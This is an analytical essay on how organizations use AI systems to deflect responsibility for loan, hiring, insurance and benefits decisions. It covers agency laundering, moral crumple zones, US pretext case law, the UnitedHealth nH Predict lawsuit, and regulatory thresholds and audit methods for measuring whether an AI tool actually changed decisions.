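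Their main example involves no technology. The chair of a university department controls its curriculum and wants to drop phlogiston studies. She could do this on her own authority, but the colleagues who specialize in the subject would be furious. She therefore hands the decision to a committee of people who she knows want the subject gone. When the specialists complain, she replies that the committee decided. She meets all five conditions of the definition:

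1. She is morally responsible for some domain, in this case the curriculum.
2. She ensures that something else, the committee, has some causal responsibility in that domain.
3. She implies that the committee has morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality.
4. She thereby obscures how far she caused the outcome herself.
5. As a result, she fails to account adequately for something she is responsible for.

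The fifth condition explains why laundering is wrong even if phlogiston studies should have been abolished. On this view, being responsible for something means that other people can fairly ask for your reasons, and the chair has made sure that nobody asks for hers. Rubel and colleagues contrast her with a second chair, who also expects a committee to abolish the subject but delegates because she believes the department should be run democratically. The second chair only has to explain why she set up the committee, and she can do so honestly.

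The second condition of agency laundering requires the technology to have some causal role. The loan officer who refused only once she had a score to point to could therefore launder her agency even though AI caused the refusal.

The officer who decided on Monday and added Wednesday's score to her letter is a harder case. The score played no part in her refusal, so on a strict reading she gave a false reason without laundering anything. But the second condition concerns a whole domain. If the score settles other applications at the same agency, it does have a causal role in lending, and that role makes her letter more credible. A looser definition, which requires only that the technology *appear* to have acted, would cover her either way.

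Rubel and colleagues also think that an organization can launder its agency through carelessness. In 2017 ProPublica found that Facebook's automated system let advertisers target users who had described themselves in their profiles as "Jew hater", and suggested further categories to enlarge the audience. Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said the company had "never intended or anticipated" this use. Rubel and colleagues accept this but still count the case as laundering, because the focus on the algorithm drew attention away from Facebook's choice to sell advertising with so little human oversight. They think Facebook's degree of responsibility depends on whether it knew of the problem or was merely negligent, but that it laundered its responsibility in either case.

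This fits awkwardly with the example of the two chairs, who differ mainly in their motives. The two examples are compatible if a motive matters only when it is something the person ought to explain. Only the first chair has a plan to disclose. On this reading, an officer who has sincerely convinced herself that the 82 was the reason for the decision is still giving an inadequate account, though she deserves less blame than one who knows it wasn't.

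### Who answers in each case

If AI did not change the decision, the lending agency is as responsible for it as it would have been without any software. Citing a score does not make an unfair refusal fairer, and even if the refusal was fair, the agency has given the applicant a false reason for it. The vendor that built the tool usually bears little responsibility in her case because, even if it sold a bad product, the product did not cause the refusal.

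Suppose instead that the score persuaded the officer. Managers at the agency chose the tool, set the cutoff at 75 and decided how far officers should rely on the result. They knew that using the tool would lead to some refusals, so they are responsible for those refusals, and the officer is responsible for how she used the score. The vendor may also be responsible, for instance if it hid a known defect or advertised an accuracy it had never tested. The vendor's responsibility wouldn't reduce the agency's, because several parties can each be fully responsible for the same outcome. The judge in the humanities grants case reasoned similarly when she called ChatGPT the government's chosen instrument.

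Whether AI changed the decision therefore matters more for the vendor than for the agency, which is responsible for the decision either way. It also matters for the remedy, because repairing a faulty score will help applicants only if officers follow the score rather than making up their minds beforehand.

### "It would have happened anyway"

An organization might argue that it isn't responsible for using a bad score if it would have refused the applicant anyway. The Minnesota Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1920, in *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway*. A locomotive had started a fire that may have merged with another before it reached the plaintiff's property. The court held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a material part of the cause, even if the other fire would have done the same damage. Otherwise, two people who each started a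 fire could both avoid liability by blaming the other's fire.

The excuse is even weaker for the lending agency when an applicant has both a high score and unpaid city fines. The agency adopted the score and wrote the rule about fines, so it can't use one to excuse the other.

The argument is stronger when the question is compensation. If the rule about fines is lawful and officers always apply it, the applicant would not have received the loan even with a correct score. She may deserve a truthful explanation even if she does not deserve the loan.

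A vendor can bear some responsibility even when its tool made no difference to the result. If its software wrongly refused the applicant before her file reached a reviewer who would also have refused her, the software still caused the refusal. A score that nobody read played no part in it.

### Contesting the wrong thing

A false reason can harm the applicant even if she had no claim to the loan. Suppose the letter gives her score as the reason, but the director has quietly decided to stop lending to self-employed people. She spends three months collecting payslips and bank statements to show that her income is steadier than it looks. Her score falls from 82 to 60, and the agency refuses her again. If the first letter had mentioned the policy, she could have challenged it, complained to the city council or gone straight to another lender.

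Other self-employed applicants are in the same position, but each has a different score to dispute, so they may never discover that they share a grievance. The director also avoids defending the policy in public. This harm is usually smaller than that of a wrongful refusal, and hard to value in money. US credit regulation nevertheless makes giving accurate reasons a separate duty. A lender that refuses someone must give specific reasons that describe the factors it actually considered. A letter citing a score that nobody used would seem to breach that duty even if the refusal was justified.

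### Blaming the nearest person

People can also make the opposite mistake and blame a person for what a system did. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares that person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organization behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the startled crew stalled the plane. Elish argues that focusing on pilot error neglects a design that left the pilots little to do in normal flight and then handed them control in an emergency.

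A loan officer could be in the same position if she gets four minutes for each file and her supervisor questions every departure from the score. If the tool makes a bad mistake, the agency can point out that an officer made the final decision and signed the letter. How far the decision was really hers depends on whether she had the time and information to form her own view, and whether she could disagree without being punished. If she could neither form her own view nor disagree safely, she is responsible mainly for signing a letter that implied a proper review. Observers may overestimate her responsibility, since people in one set of experiments held a bank employee more responsible for a mistake when the employee's partner was AI.

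An organization can also use both kinds of misdirection, telling applicants that the computer decided and telling a court that an officer did.

### False and mixed reasons in US law

US law has no general rule against giving a false reason for a decision. The legal consequences depend on who gave the false reason and what the real reason was.

Private employers can usually dismiss people for any reason that no law forbids. A company that blames AI for layoffs it made to save money has therefore not broken discrimination law, though investors might have a claim if it misled them. In discrimination cases, a false explanation matters mainly as evidence of an illegal motive. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a worker doesn't automatically win by showing that the employer's explanation is false. But *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000) allows a jury to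 infer discrimination from the falsehood if the worker has also made a basic case. Suppose a firm tells a 58-year-old bookkeeper that AI has replaced her, then hires a 30-year-old to do the same work. The claim about AI is false, and a jury could conclude that the real reason was her age.

Often the employer had both a legal and an illegal reason. In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), a school board declined to renew a teacher's contract. Its reasons included that he had told a radio station about a memo on how teachers should dress and that he had made obscene gestures at students. The lower courts had treated what he told the station as protected speech. The Supreme Court held that a worker must first show that protected speech was a motivating factor. The employer can then escape liability by proving that it would have made the same decision without the speech. The Court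 didn't want a teacher to end up better off because he had spoken.

In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), the Court applied a similar rule to sex discrimination. The accounting firm had not made Ann Hopkins a partner, and one partner had advised her to walk, talk and dress more femininely. Congress changed the rule in 1991. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway is still liable, but it doesn't have to pay damages or reinstate the worker. In age discrimination cases, and in retaliation cases under Title VII, the Supreme Court has since required the worker to prove that the employer would not have made the decision without the illegal motive.

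An employer that cites AI can raise this "same decision" defense in two ways. If a manager rejected a woman because of her sex and also had a low AI score for her, the employer will argue that it would have rejected her for the score alone. If the employer relied on an AI tool that scored women lower because of their sex, it will argue that it would have rejected her without the tool.

The employer's own records may undermine either argument. If managers rejected only 40 of the last 100 men with the same low score, the score probably wasn't enough by itself to cause a rejection. Under the main opinion in *Price Waterhouse*, a legitimate reason doesn't help an employer if it did not motivate the decision at the time, so the employer can't rely on a score that arrived after the decision.

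Federal agencies face a different rule, set in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from profiting from shares they bought while the company was reorganizing, citing principles from earlier court decisions. The Supreme Court found that those decisions didn't support the order. It refused to consider whether the agency could have justified the order on other grounds, because a court should judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave.

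If a federal lender told an applicant that it refused her because of a score of 82, and the score turned out to be worthless, its lawyers could not defend the refusal by citing her unpaid fines instead. "We would have refused anyway" is a defense under *Mt. Healthy* but usually not under *Chenery*, although courts can overlook an error that plainly made no difference. Even if the applicant won, the lender could refuse her again and cite the fines. The agency in *Chenery* reconsidered, reached the same result based on its own reasoning, and won when the case returned to the Supreme Court in 1947.

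Under *Chenery*, courts judge an agency's decision by its stated reasons, but that doesn't ensure those reasons were the real ones. *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the census case, partly fills that gap. The Supreme Court accepted that the Secretary had the power to ask about citizenship and that the evidence could support doing so, but it sent the decision back because the voting-rights explanation appeared contrived. The administration then dropped the question.

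An agency head who decided in January to close a benefits program, then ordered an AI analysis in March to justify it, would run the same risk. But courts normally look only at the record the agency supplies, and challengers need strong evidence of bad faith to get them to look further. If emails showing the January decision never come out, the AI analysis may pass as the real reason.

### nH Predict and the promise of a doctor

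*Chenery* and the census ruling don't govern private insurers, whose customers often have to rely on their contracts. In a pending lawsuit, patients and their families accuse UnitedHealth of hiding that software made decisions the company attributes to doctors.

The case concerns Medicare Advantage, through which private companies provide federal health insurance, mainly to older Americans. A tool called nH Predict compares a patient with past patients to estimate, among other things, how long she will stay in a skilled nursing facility. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026) writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter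 is a critic of the insurance industry, and UnitedHealth denies liability.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims continue. The plan documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions. He called the dispute a matter of "basic contract principles", according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. The patients can win on these claims without proving that nH Predict was inaccurate, but they do have to show what role it played.

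UnitedHealth Group says in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) that the nH Predict tool never denies care. According to the memorandum, about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other professionals, use the tool to plan for patients' discharge and to help set the dates on which they review each case. They can approve coverage but not refuse it. Only doctors can refuse it, and the company says they do so without relying on nH Predict. It employs about 122 of these doctors through its subsidiary naviHealth.

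The review dates could matter. Suppose the tool forecasts that a patient will leave on day 19, and the coordinator schedules a review for that day instead of day 26. A doctor might then end coverage a week earlier than they otherwise would have, without seeing the forecast. AI would have caused the patient to lose a week of coverage, even though the doctor decided honestly and independently. UnitedHealth says coordinators set the schedule by their own clinical judgment, so the tool's effect on review dates depends on how closely they follow it.

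The evidence against UnitedHealth is suggestive so far. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the news site STAT reported that internal documents set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. That target would give staff a strong reason to follow the projection. The complaint also alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed, and they may have had the strongest cases. The reversals also don't show whether a doctor or the algorithm made the mistakes.

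The March 9 *Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota cites a Senate report which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The company started using the tool and naviHealth's reviewers at the same time, so the increase alone doesn't show which was responsible.

That order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents that could settle more. They cover whether its developers designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, how naviHealth paid, evaluated and disciplined coordinators and medical directors, and what the company's AI Review Board knew. The magistrate judge did not require the source code, and left open whether the tool made coverage decisions. Depending on what the documents show, one could divide moral responsibility roughly like this:

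| What the evidence might show | UnitedHealthcare, the insurer | naviHealth, which supplies the tool and the reviewers | The reviewing doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors judged every case for themselves | Kept its promise about who decides, but answers for wrongful refusals | Answers for its doctors' work, and hardly at all for the tool | Answers for the medical judgment |
| Forecasts brought reviews forward, and doctors then judged for themselves | Answers for allowing forecasts to set the timing | Answers for how its staff used the forecasts | Answers for the judgment but not the timing |
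| Targets made the doctor's review a formality | Broke its promise | Answers for the tool and the targets | Answers for signing, though less if refusing to sign would have cost the job |

naviHealth is more than an ordinary vendor because it employs the reviewers and has belonged to UnitedHealth since May 2020. UnitedHealthcare would have a duty to its customers even if naviHealth were independent, since a company that promises something in a contract can't usually escape by giving the work to someone else. The defendants have nevertheless reserved an argument that the patients "have sued the wrong party", according to a *Joint Status Report* (2025). UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) also lists the fault of third parties and of the patients themselves among its defenses.

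The suit names no individual doctor as a defendant. But UnitedHealth's main defense is that each refusal was a doctor's decision, so if the third row of the table turned out to be true, the doctors would be in Elish's crumple zone.

The patients' claim for damages avoids some of the difficulty of proving what would have happened without the tool. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), they argue that customers overpaid for their plans because they got nH Predict instead of the review process they were promised. If so, a patient could have lost money even if a careful doctor would also have refused her claim. UnitedHealth has answered with the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The magistrate judge allowed UnitedHealth to add that defense on September 1, 2026, according to the U.S. District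 Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026).

No court has yet decided whether nH Predict denied anyone care, or whether the patients can sue as a class. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, had set a December 31, 2026 deadline for the patients to ask for class status and wanted the case ready for trial by December 2027. At the September hearing, Elkins moved one deadline and asked both sides to propose new dates for others, so a trial may come later.

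## What must an audit show before it assigns responsibility?

The patients suing UnitedHealth needed a court order to get documents about how the company used nH Predict. An auditor who had such documents from the start would still have to examine decisions as well as software to learn much from them. Audits of AI systems usually test whether a tool is accurate and whether it treats groups of people differently, but seldom whether its output changed anyone's decision.

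### What a bias audit misses

Suppose an employer hires an auditor to check its recruiting software for bias against women. The software recommends interviews for 30% of women and 50% of men. The auditor divides the women's rate by the men's, gets 0.6, and reports a problem, since US regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But the recruiters never open the recommendations, and they interview 40% of each group, so repairing the software would not get more women interviews.

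At the other company, the software recommends 40% of women and 40% of men and passes its audit. The recruiters, whose manager prefers men, interview 30% of women and 50% of men, and the company cites the software in its rejection letters. If a rejected woman complains, the company can show her that the software passed.

An auditor has to find out who made the decision, whether the tool's output changed it, and who controlled that output. The organization is responsible for its decisions whatever the auditor finds, so it shouldn't be able to delay an appeal until someone has measured the tool's influence.

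### How much influence counts in law

Many laws on automated decisions apply only if a tool has enough influence, and they define "enough" in different ways.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Read literally, the rule would not cover a decision that a clerk had signed, but European data protection authorities state in their guidance that a company can't avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement.

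The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied her score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the bureau withheld the details as a trade secret and said its customers made the actual decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA could deny having decided anything while the bank claimed not to know how the score worked.

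The German court that referred the case reported that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. That is the rate at which the banks' decisions agreed with the scores, and it doesn't show how many of these borrowers the banks would have refused after their own checks. The judgment gives people rights against the credit bureau without settling that question.

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their intended use. AI for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and some other uses is high-risk, but Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they don't materially influence decisions. The exemption could cover software that only converts application forms into a standard format, but it never covers systems that profile people. The company that supplies the system makes this assessment before selling it, when nobody knows how closely customers' staff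 will follow the output. A benefits score is therefore still high-risk even if caseworkers ignore it. The high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for these uses.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring and promotion. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score a weight of 30% and each of two interviews 35% is not covered by the law, even if the score decides most close cases.

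Colorado's new AI law has a test that sounds closer to the definition of an AI-caused decision. Under Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a tool "materially influences" a decision about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, education, healthcare or public benefits if its output is more than a trivial factor and also affects the outcome. The 2024 act it replaces, which the state never put into practice, asked whether AI was a "substantial factor". That was probably a higher bar, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on May 14, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it.

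A lender might have to comply with the statute even if a tool's score left the result unchanged. "Affects the outcome" could mean that the result would have been different without the tool, but under the statute a tool can do this by scoring or recommending, or by "otherwise meaningfully altering how a consequential decision is made".

### Colorado's presumption

Regulators can't see what would have happened without a tool, so Colorado's Attorney General has proposed presuming, under certain conditions, that the tool materially influenced the decision. According to the law firm Seyfarth, both versions of the presumption in the August 2026 draft rules apply if the output relates to the individual, the decision-maker reviews it, and it is consistent with the outcome. Under one version, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, an employer could rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker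 had recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output. The other version would make it easier for companies to argue that their technology falls outside the law, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026).

The Attorney General's office chose that easier version for its interim draft of October 6. A company can rebut the presumption, for example, with evidence that someone independently reviewed substantial information. The US Chamber of Commerce still objects to the presumption. In the Chamber's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues that the test "conflates correlation with causation" because it covers a trained reviewer who reaches the same answer as the tool on independent grounds.

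The Chamber is right that a decision's agreement with the tool's advice is weak evidence that the tool caused it. At the lending agency, the presumption would cover all 620 refusals that matched the tool's advice, including the 560 that the tool did not cause. But a presumption only determines who must produce the evidence. Because the agency has the logs and the applicant has only a letter, a rule that made her prove the tool's influence would protect almost any organization that withheld its records.

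Independent review is also an imperfect rebuttal, because an officer can form her own opinion of an applicant and still refuse only because she can blame the score.

### California's two tests

California's privacy agency has written rules for automated decisions that take effect on January 1, 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that the rules cover only technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. A person counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. She could meet all three conditions and still agree with the tool every time, and the test doesn't measure how often she would have made the same decision without it.

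Senate Bill 947, which Governor Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, covers discipline and dismissal starting July 1, 2027. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system for these decisions. If it "primarily relies" on one, a person must corroborate the output, using the data behind it or other information such as personnel files and witness interviews. The employer may not use output that the person can't corroborate. It must also give the employee written notice that it relied primarily on the system.

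The law doesn't define "primarily". Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to discipline a worker, the employer has to prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

Corroboration should catch some errors, such as a warning about an absence that the employee's manager had approved, but it is much weaker against pretext. A manager who has already decided to fire someone can usually find something in the personnel file that supports a low score, which gives the employer two seemingly legitimate reasons for the dismissal. Workers will also have less evidence to challenge the dismissal than lawmakers first intended. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) lists earlier versions of the bill that would have given workers a copy of their own data for the previous 12 months and a right to sue. The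 final law gives them a description of the data and leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

| Rule | How much influence counts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Automated processing alone, including a score on which a lender "draws strongly" | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | The system could materially influence decisions, or it profiles people | High-risk rules originally due in August 2026; the Commission proposed a delay |
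| New York City's Local Law 144 | The output decides alone, outweighs every other criterion or overrules other conclusions | In force |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | The output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | Due to start January 1, 2027 |
| California's privacy rules | The business uses the output without human involvement | Due to start January 1, 2027 |
| California's SB 947 | The employer "primarily relies" on the output | Starts July 1, 2027 |

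### One account for the public and another for the regulator

These thresholds give organizations a reason to downplay their tools to regulators, though they may want to emphasize them to everyone else. An insurer could write to a customer that "our AI model found your claim to be outside the normal range" and tell the state regulator that trained staff make every decision. Both statements could be true of the same claim, but the customer would blame the model and the regulator would have no reason to examine it.

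The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, asked Colorado to presume that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law if "a human retains full decision authority", even when the decision process refers to their output (CCIA, 2026). But people can have the authority to depart from a tool's recommendations and rarely do so. Immigration officers could still release detainees after their agency removed the "release" recommendation from its tool in 2017, but releases fell by half.

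Regulators could treat public statements as evidence. If a company has told customers or investors that its AI made a decision, regulators could require it to comply with the law on automated decisions or correct the statement. Colorado's presumption, as Crenshaw and the law firms describe it, doesn't depend on what the company has said. A rule based on public statements wouldn't prove that the tool had any influence, because the company may have been boasting. But it would make boasting riskier, and it would help with contradictions like those between what New York employers say about AI and what they put in their layoff notices.

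### What happened under Local Law 144

New York City offers the best evidence so far of what happens when employers judge for themselves how much a tool influences their decisions. An employer covered by Local Law 144 must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, or how often it gives them high scores. The law does not require anyone to check whether recruiters followed the tool, so the audit could miss the problem at both of the hypothetical employers.

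In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. This doesn't show that the others broke the law. Some may have used no automated hiring tool, and others may have decided that theirs had too little influence on decisions for the law to apply. Employers don't have to publish that judgment, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer that posted nothing was complying. The researchers call this "null compliance".

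Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to conclude that the law didn't apply to them, so published audits are a poor guide to the tools employers use.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department relied mostly on complaints and had received only two. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Three-quarters of their test calls to the city's 311 hotline about these tools never reached the right department.

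The lack of complaints is not surprising, since candidates are unlikely to complain about software that nobody has told them about. The 17 cases are only possible violations, partly because it is hard to tell from outside whether a tool meets the law's test. Better enforcement would probably produce more published audits, but those audits would not show how many hiring decisions the tools changed, because the law does not require them to report this.

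### Five steps for an audit

An audit that is meant to assign responsibility could proceed as follows.

1. The auditor fixes whose decision to examine. A director may choose a policy, a manager may set the tool's threshold, and a caseworker may decide one person's case. AI can change any of these without changing the others.
2. The auditor obtains every version of the tool in use during the period, with its thresholds, its change log and the records of overrides. For a language model, this includes the prompts, meaning the instructions that staff or developers gave it. The log should show who ordered each change.
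3. The auditor dates the first step that would have been hard to reverse, and compares that date with the output's.
4. The auditor compares decisions made with the output to a sample made without it, ideally by hiding it in randomly chosen cases. An outage or a delayed rollout can serve as a weaker substitute.
5. The auditor compares the reasons that staff gave one another with the reasons the organization gave to applicants, investors and regulators.

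Many organizations could not supply the records for the second step. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes benefits systems that kept no audit trail, so people had trouble finding out why they had lost their benefits. In 2016 Arkansas, hoping to save money, replaced nurses' assessments of disabled people at home with an algorithm. It reduced an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". Officials later admitted in court that they did not know how the algorithm worked.

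Colorado's law will require organizations to keep records for at least three years to show that they have complied. The records "may include" version numbers and change logs, but the statute doesn't mention overrides, so an auditor could still lack evidence for the later steps.

The state's proposed notices would help more with the last step. Under the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an organization would have to describe the roles of the tool and any human reviewer after an adverse decision, and give the specific principal reasons for it. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord who charges a higher deposit because of a risk score of 82 out of 100 has to disclose the score and the rental and credit history behind it. An auditor could check such a notice against the landlord's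 emails.

### A home-care agency under audit

A hypothetical state agency pays for home care. A language model reads each recipient's file, rates their need from 0 to 100, and recommends fewer hours of care if the rating is below a threshold. In its letters, the agency says, "Our AI assessment found that you need less help." The agency has told its regulator that the AI only supports caseworkers, who make every decision.

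The auditor first separates the decisions. The director set a target of saving 15% on home care, the deputy director controls the model's settings, and caseworkers decide each case.

The change log shows that the model went into use in January with a threshold of 40. The vendor changed nothing, but in March the deputy director raised the threshold to 50 and added an instruction to the prompt to assume that relatives can help unless the file indicates otherwise.

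The director's savings target dates from the previous November, before the agency had the model, so the model didn't cause it. But the model may have affected who lost care and how many people did.

To estimate how many reductions in care the ratings caused, the auditor has the software hide its ratings in 500 of the next 2,500 reviews, chosen at random. Caseworkers reduce care in 150 of those 500 cases (30%) and in 900 of the 2,000 cases where they can see the rating (45%). By Tian and Pearl's lower limit, the visible ratings caused at least a third of the 900 reductions, or about 300. Allowing for chance, that minimum could be roughly 210 to 390.

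In another 120 of the 900 cases, the logs show that the caseworker told the recipient about the reduction before the rating appeared, so those reductions were very probably only AI-justified. That leaves about 480 cases that the audit can't classify.

The auditor also reruns the 900 files with January's prompt and threshold. The model recommends less care for 520 people under these old settings, compared with 800 under the new ones, so the deputy director's changes account for 280 of the recommendations. The changes didn't necessarily cause 280 reductions, because caseworkers don't always follow the model. The auditor has to run each file several times, since a language model can give different answers to the same file. The test is impossible if the vendor has withdrawn the old version of the model.

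Finally, the auditor reads the internal messages. Supervisors discuss the savings target every week and hardly mention the ratings, except in one instruction that requires caseworkers to give written reasons for keeping someone's hours despite a low rating, but not for reducing them. The letters to recipients and the filing to the regulator both leave out the savings target.

On this evidence, the director is responsible for the target and the deputy director for the settings. The agency is responsible for the letters that gave recipients an incomplete reason. Caseworkers share responsibility for the cases they decided, though the instruction made it harder for them to protect people. The audit found no defect in the vendor's product, so it gives no grounds for blaming the vendor.

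The agency should reopen all 900 cases. It can't identify the 300 or more people who lost care because of the ratings, and none of the 900 received an adequate explanation. Restoring the old settings would help some of them, but probably not the 120 whose caseworkers had decided first.

### Who answers for each finding

Other audits would produce different findings, and several of the following could be true of one organization.

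| What the audit finds | Who mainly answers | What would help the people affected |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders chose the result first, and staff would have carried it out without the tool | The leaders, and whoever approved the misleading explanation | A challenge to the policy and an accurate explanation |
| A manager changed a threshold or prompt, and decisions changed with it | The manager and the organization | Reopening the cases that the change affected |
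| A defect produced wrong output, and staff followed it | The vendor, if it knew or should have tested; the organization, for how it chose and used the tool | A repaired tool and new decisions |
| Staff had the time and freedom to disagree but copied the output | The staff and their supervisors | A proper review by someone else |
| Staff had minutes per case, or faced penalties for disagreeing | The managers who set those conditions | Different working conditions and new decisions |
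| One employee decided first and added the output later | That employee, and any supervisor who encouraged it | A review of the real reason |
| The records are missing | The organization, for failing to keep them | A new decision with proper records |

Blaming the vendor takes the most evidence, because the auditor has to show both that a defect changed the output and that the output changed decisions.

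Without the row for missing records, the surest way to avoid an adverse finding would be to keep no logs. The row may still seem harsh on organizations that are merely careless. An auditor can hold an organization responsible for its records without claiming to know what caused its decisions.

### Staged logs and symbolic audits

An auditor depends on records that the audited organization controls. In the humanities grants case, the government's first set of documents contained nothing about ChatGPT. An auditor can ask the vendor for its logs and check them against the organization's for gaps, but this won't recover conversations that nobody recorded.

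Organizations can also stage the records they keep. If auditors accept a judgment entered before the output appears as proof of independence, managers will want such an entry in every file. A caseworker can type "reduce" after two seconds, or glance at the rating on a colleague's screen first. Auditors can partly check these entries by comparing them with judgments on similar files where nobody could see the rating. If the entries agree with the tool 95% of the time, and the judgments made with the rating hidden agree 80% of the time, caseworkers have probably been looking at the rating first.

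The software can also determine which reasons staff can record. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, describes eCAT, a program that disability examiners at the US Social Security Administration must use. It leads them through a series of screens and generates the official explanation of each decision. The agency once changed the program to stop examiners from mistakenly basing a decision on one particular rule. Talbert worries that if a program blocks a permissible line of reasoning, it never appears in the explanation, and a court cannot tell that it is missing. Override records have the same weakness. If the menu offers only "new medical evidence" and "data error" as reasons for disagreeing, an auditor won't learn from them that most caseworkers thought the threshold was too high.

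An audit can itself be for show. Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often check an organization's systems of control instead of its work, and that organizations respond by building systems that are easy to check. An auditor of the home-care agency might confirm that it has an AI policy, a review committee and a training course without examining any reductions. Power drew mainly on the spread of auditing in Britain in the 1980s and 1990s. He offered an explanation of how audits become empty but did not measure how many do.

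American courts provide more systematic evidence. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) analyzed about a thousand federal employment discrimination rulings from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' grievance procedures and similar structures without examining whether they worked. Regulators could do the same with AI. Under California's privacy rules, it matters whether a reviewer understands the output and has the authority to change the decision, and an organization can document both with a training certificate and a job description.

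When someone appeals a decision, Colorado's law requires "meaningful human review" to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must consider primary evidence and "not default to the system output". A certificate can't establish that a reviewer did this, so an auditor would have to look at how often the reviewer reversed a decision, what evidence she read, and what she decided when she couldn't see the tool's answer.

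## How much of AI's reported influence on institutions is real?

An audit can estimate how many decisions a tool changed at one agency, but nobody audits a whole economy. Claims about AI's influence on institutions therefore usually rest on two easier measures, the number of decisions that organizations attribute to AI and the number of organizations that say they use it. Either can overstate AI's influence by including decisions that AI did not cause, and can also understate it by leaving out decisions that AI caused but nobody credited to it.

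### Two errors in one sum

The two errors fit into one identity:

**True influence = (cited decisions × share of them that AI caused) + caused decisions that nobody cited**

At the lending agency, all 620 refusal letters cited the tool, but it caused only 60 of the refusals (9.7%). It also caused 40 approvals, so it changed 100 decisions in total. Counting the refusal letters would give a figure about six times too high and would leave out the 40 approvals.

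US employers attributed 142,393 planned job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. The shares and the uncited cuts in this table are invented to show the range.

| Share of the cited cuts that AI caused | Uncited cuts that AI caused | Total that AI caused |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | about 28,500 |
| 20% | 113,900 | about 142,400 |
| 80% | 50,000 | about 163,900 |

In the middle row, the reported total is almost exactly right, even though four in five of the workers it counts lost their jobs for reasons other than AI. The total also misses about the same number of workers who did lose their jobs to AI, so the two errors cancel.

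National employment totals can't narrow this range, because even 163,900 jobs are only about 0.1% of US employment. Elena Magrini, an economist at Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the labor data do not show AI replacing workers "en masse". She may well be right, but her statement is compatible with all three rows of the table.

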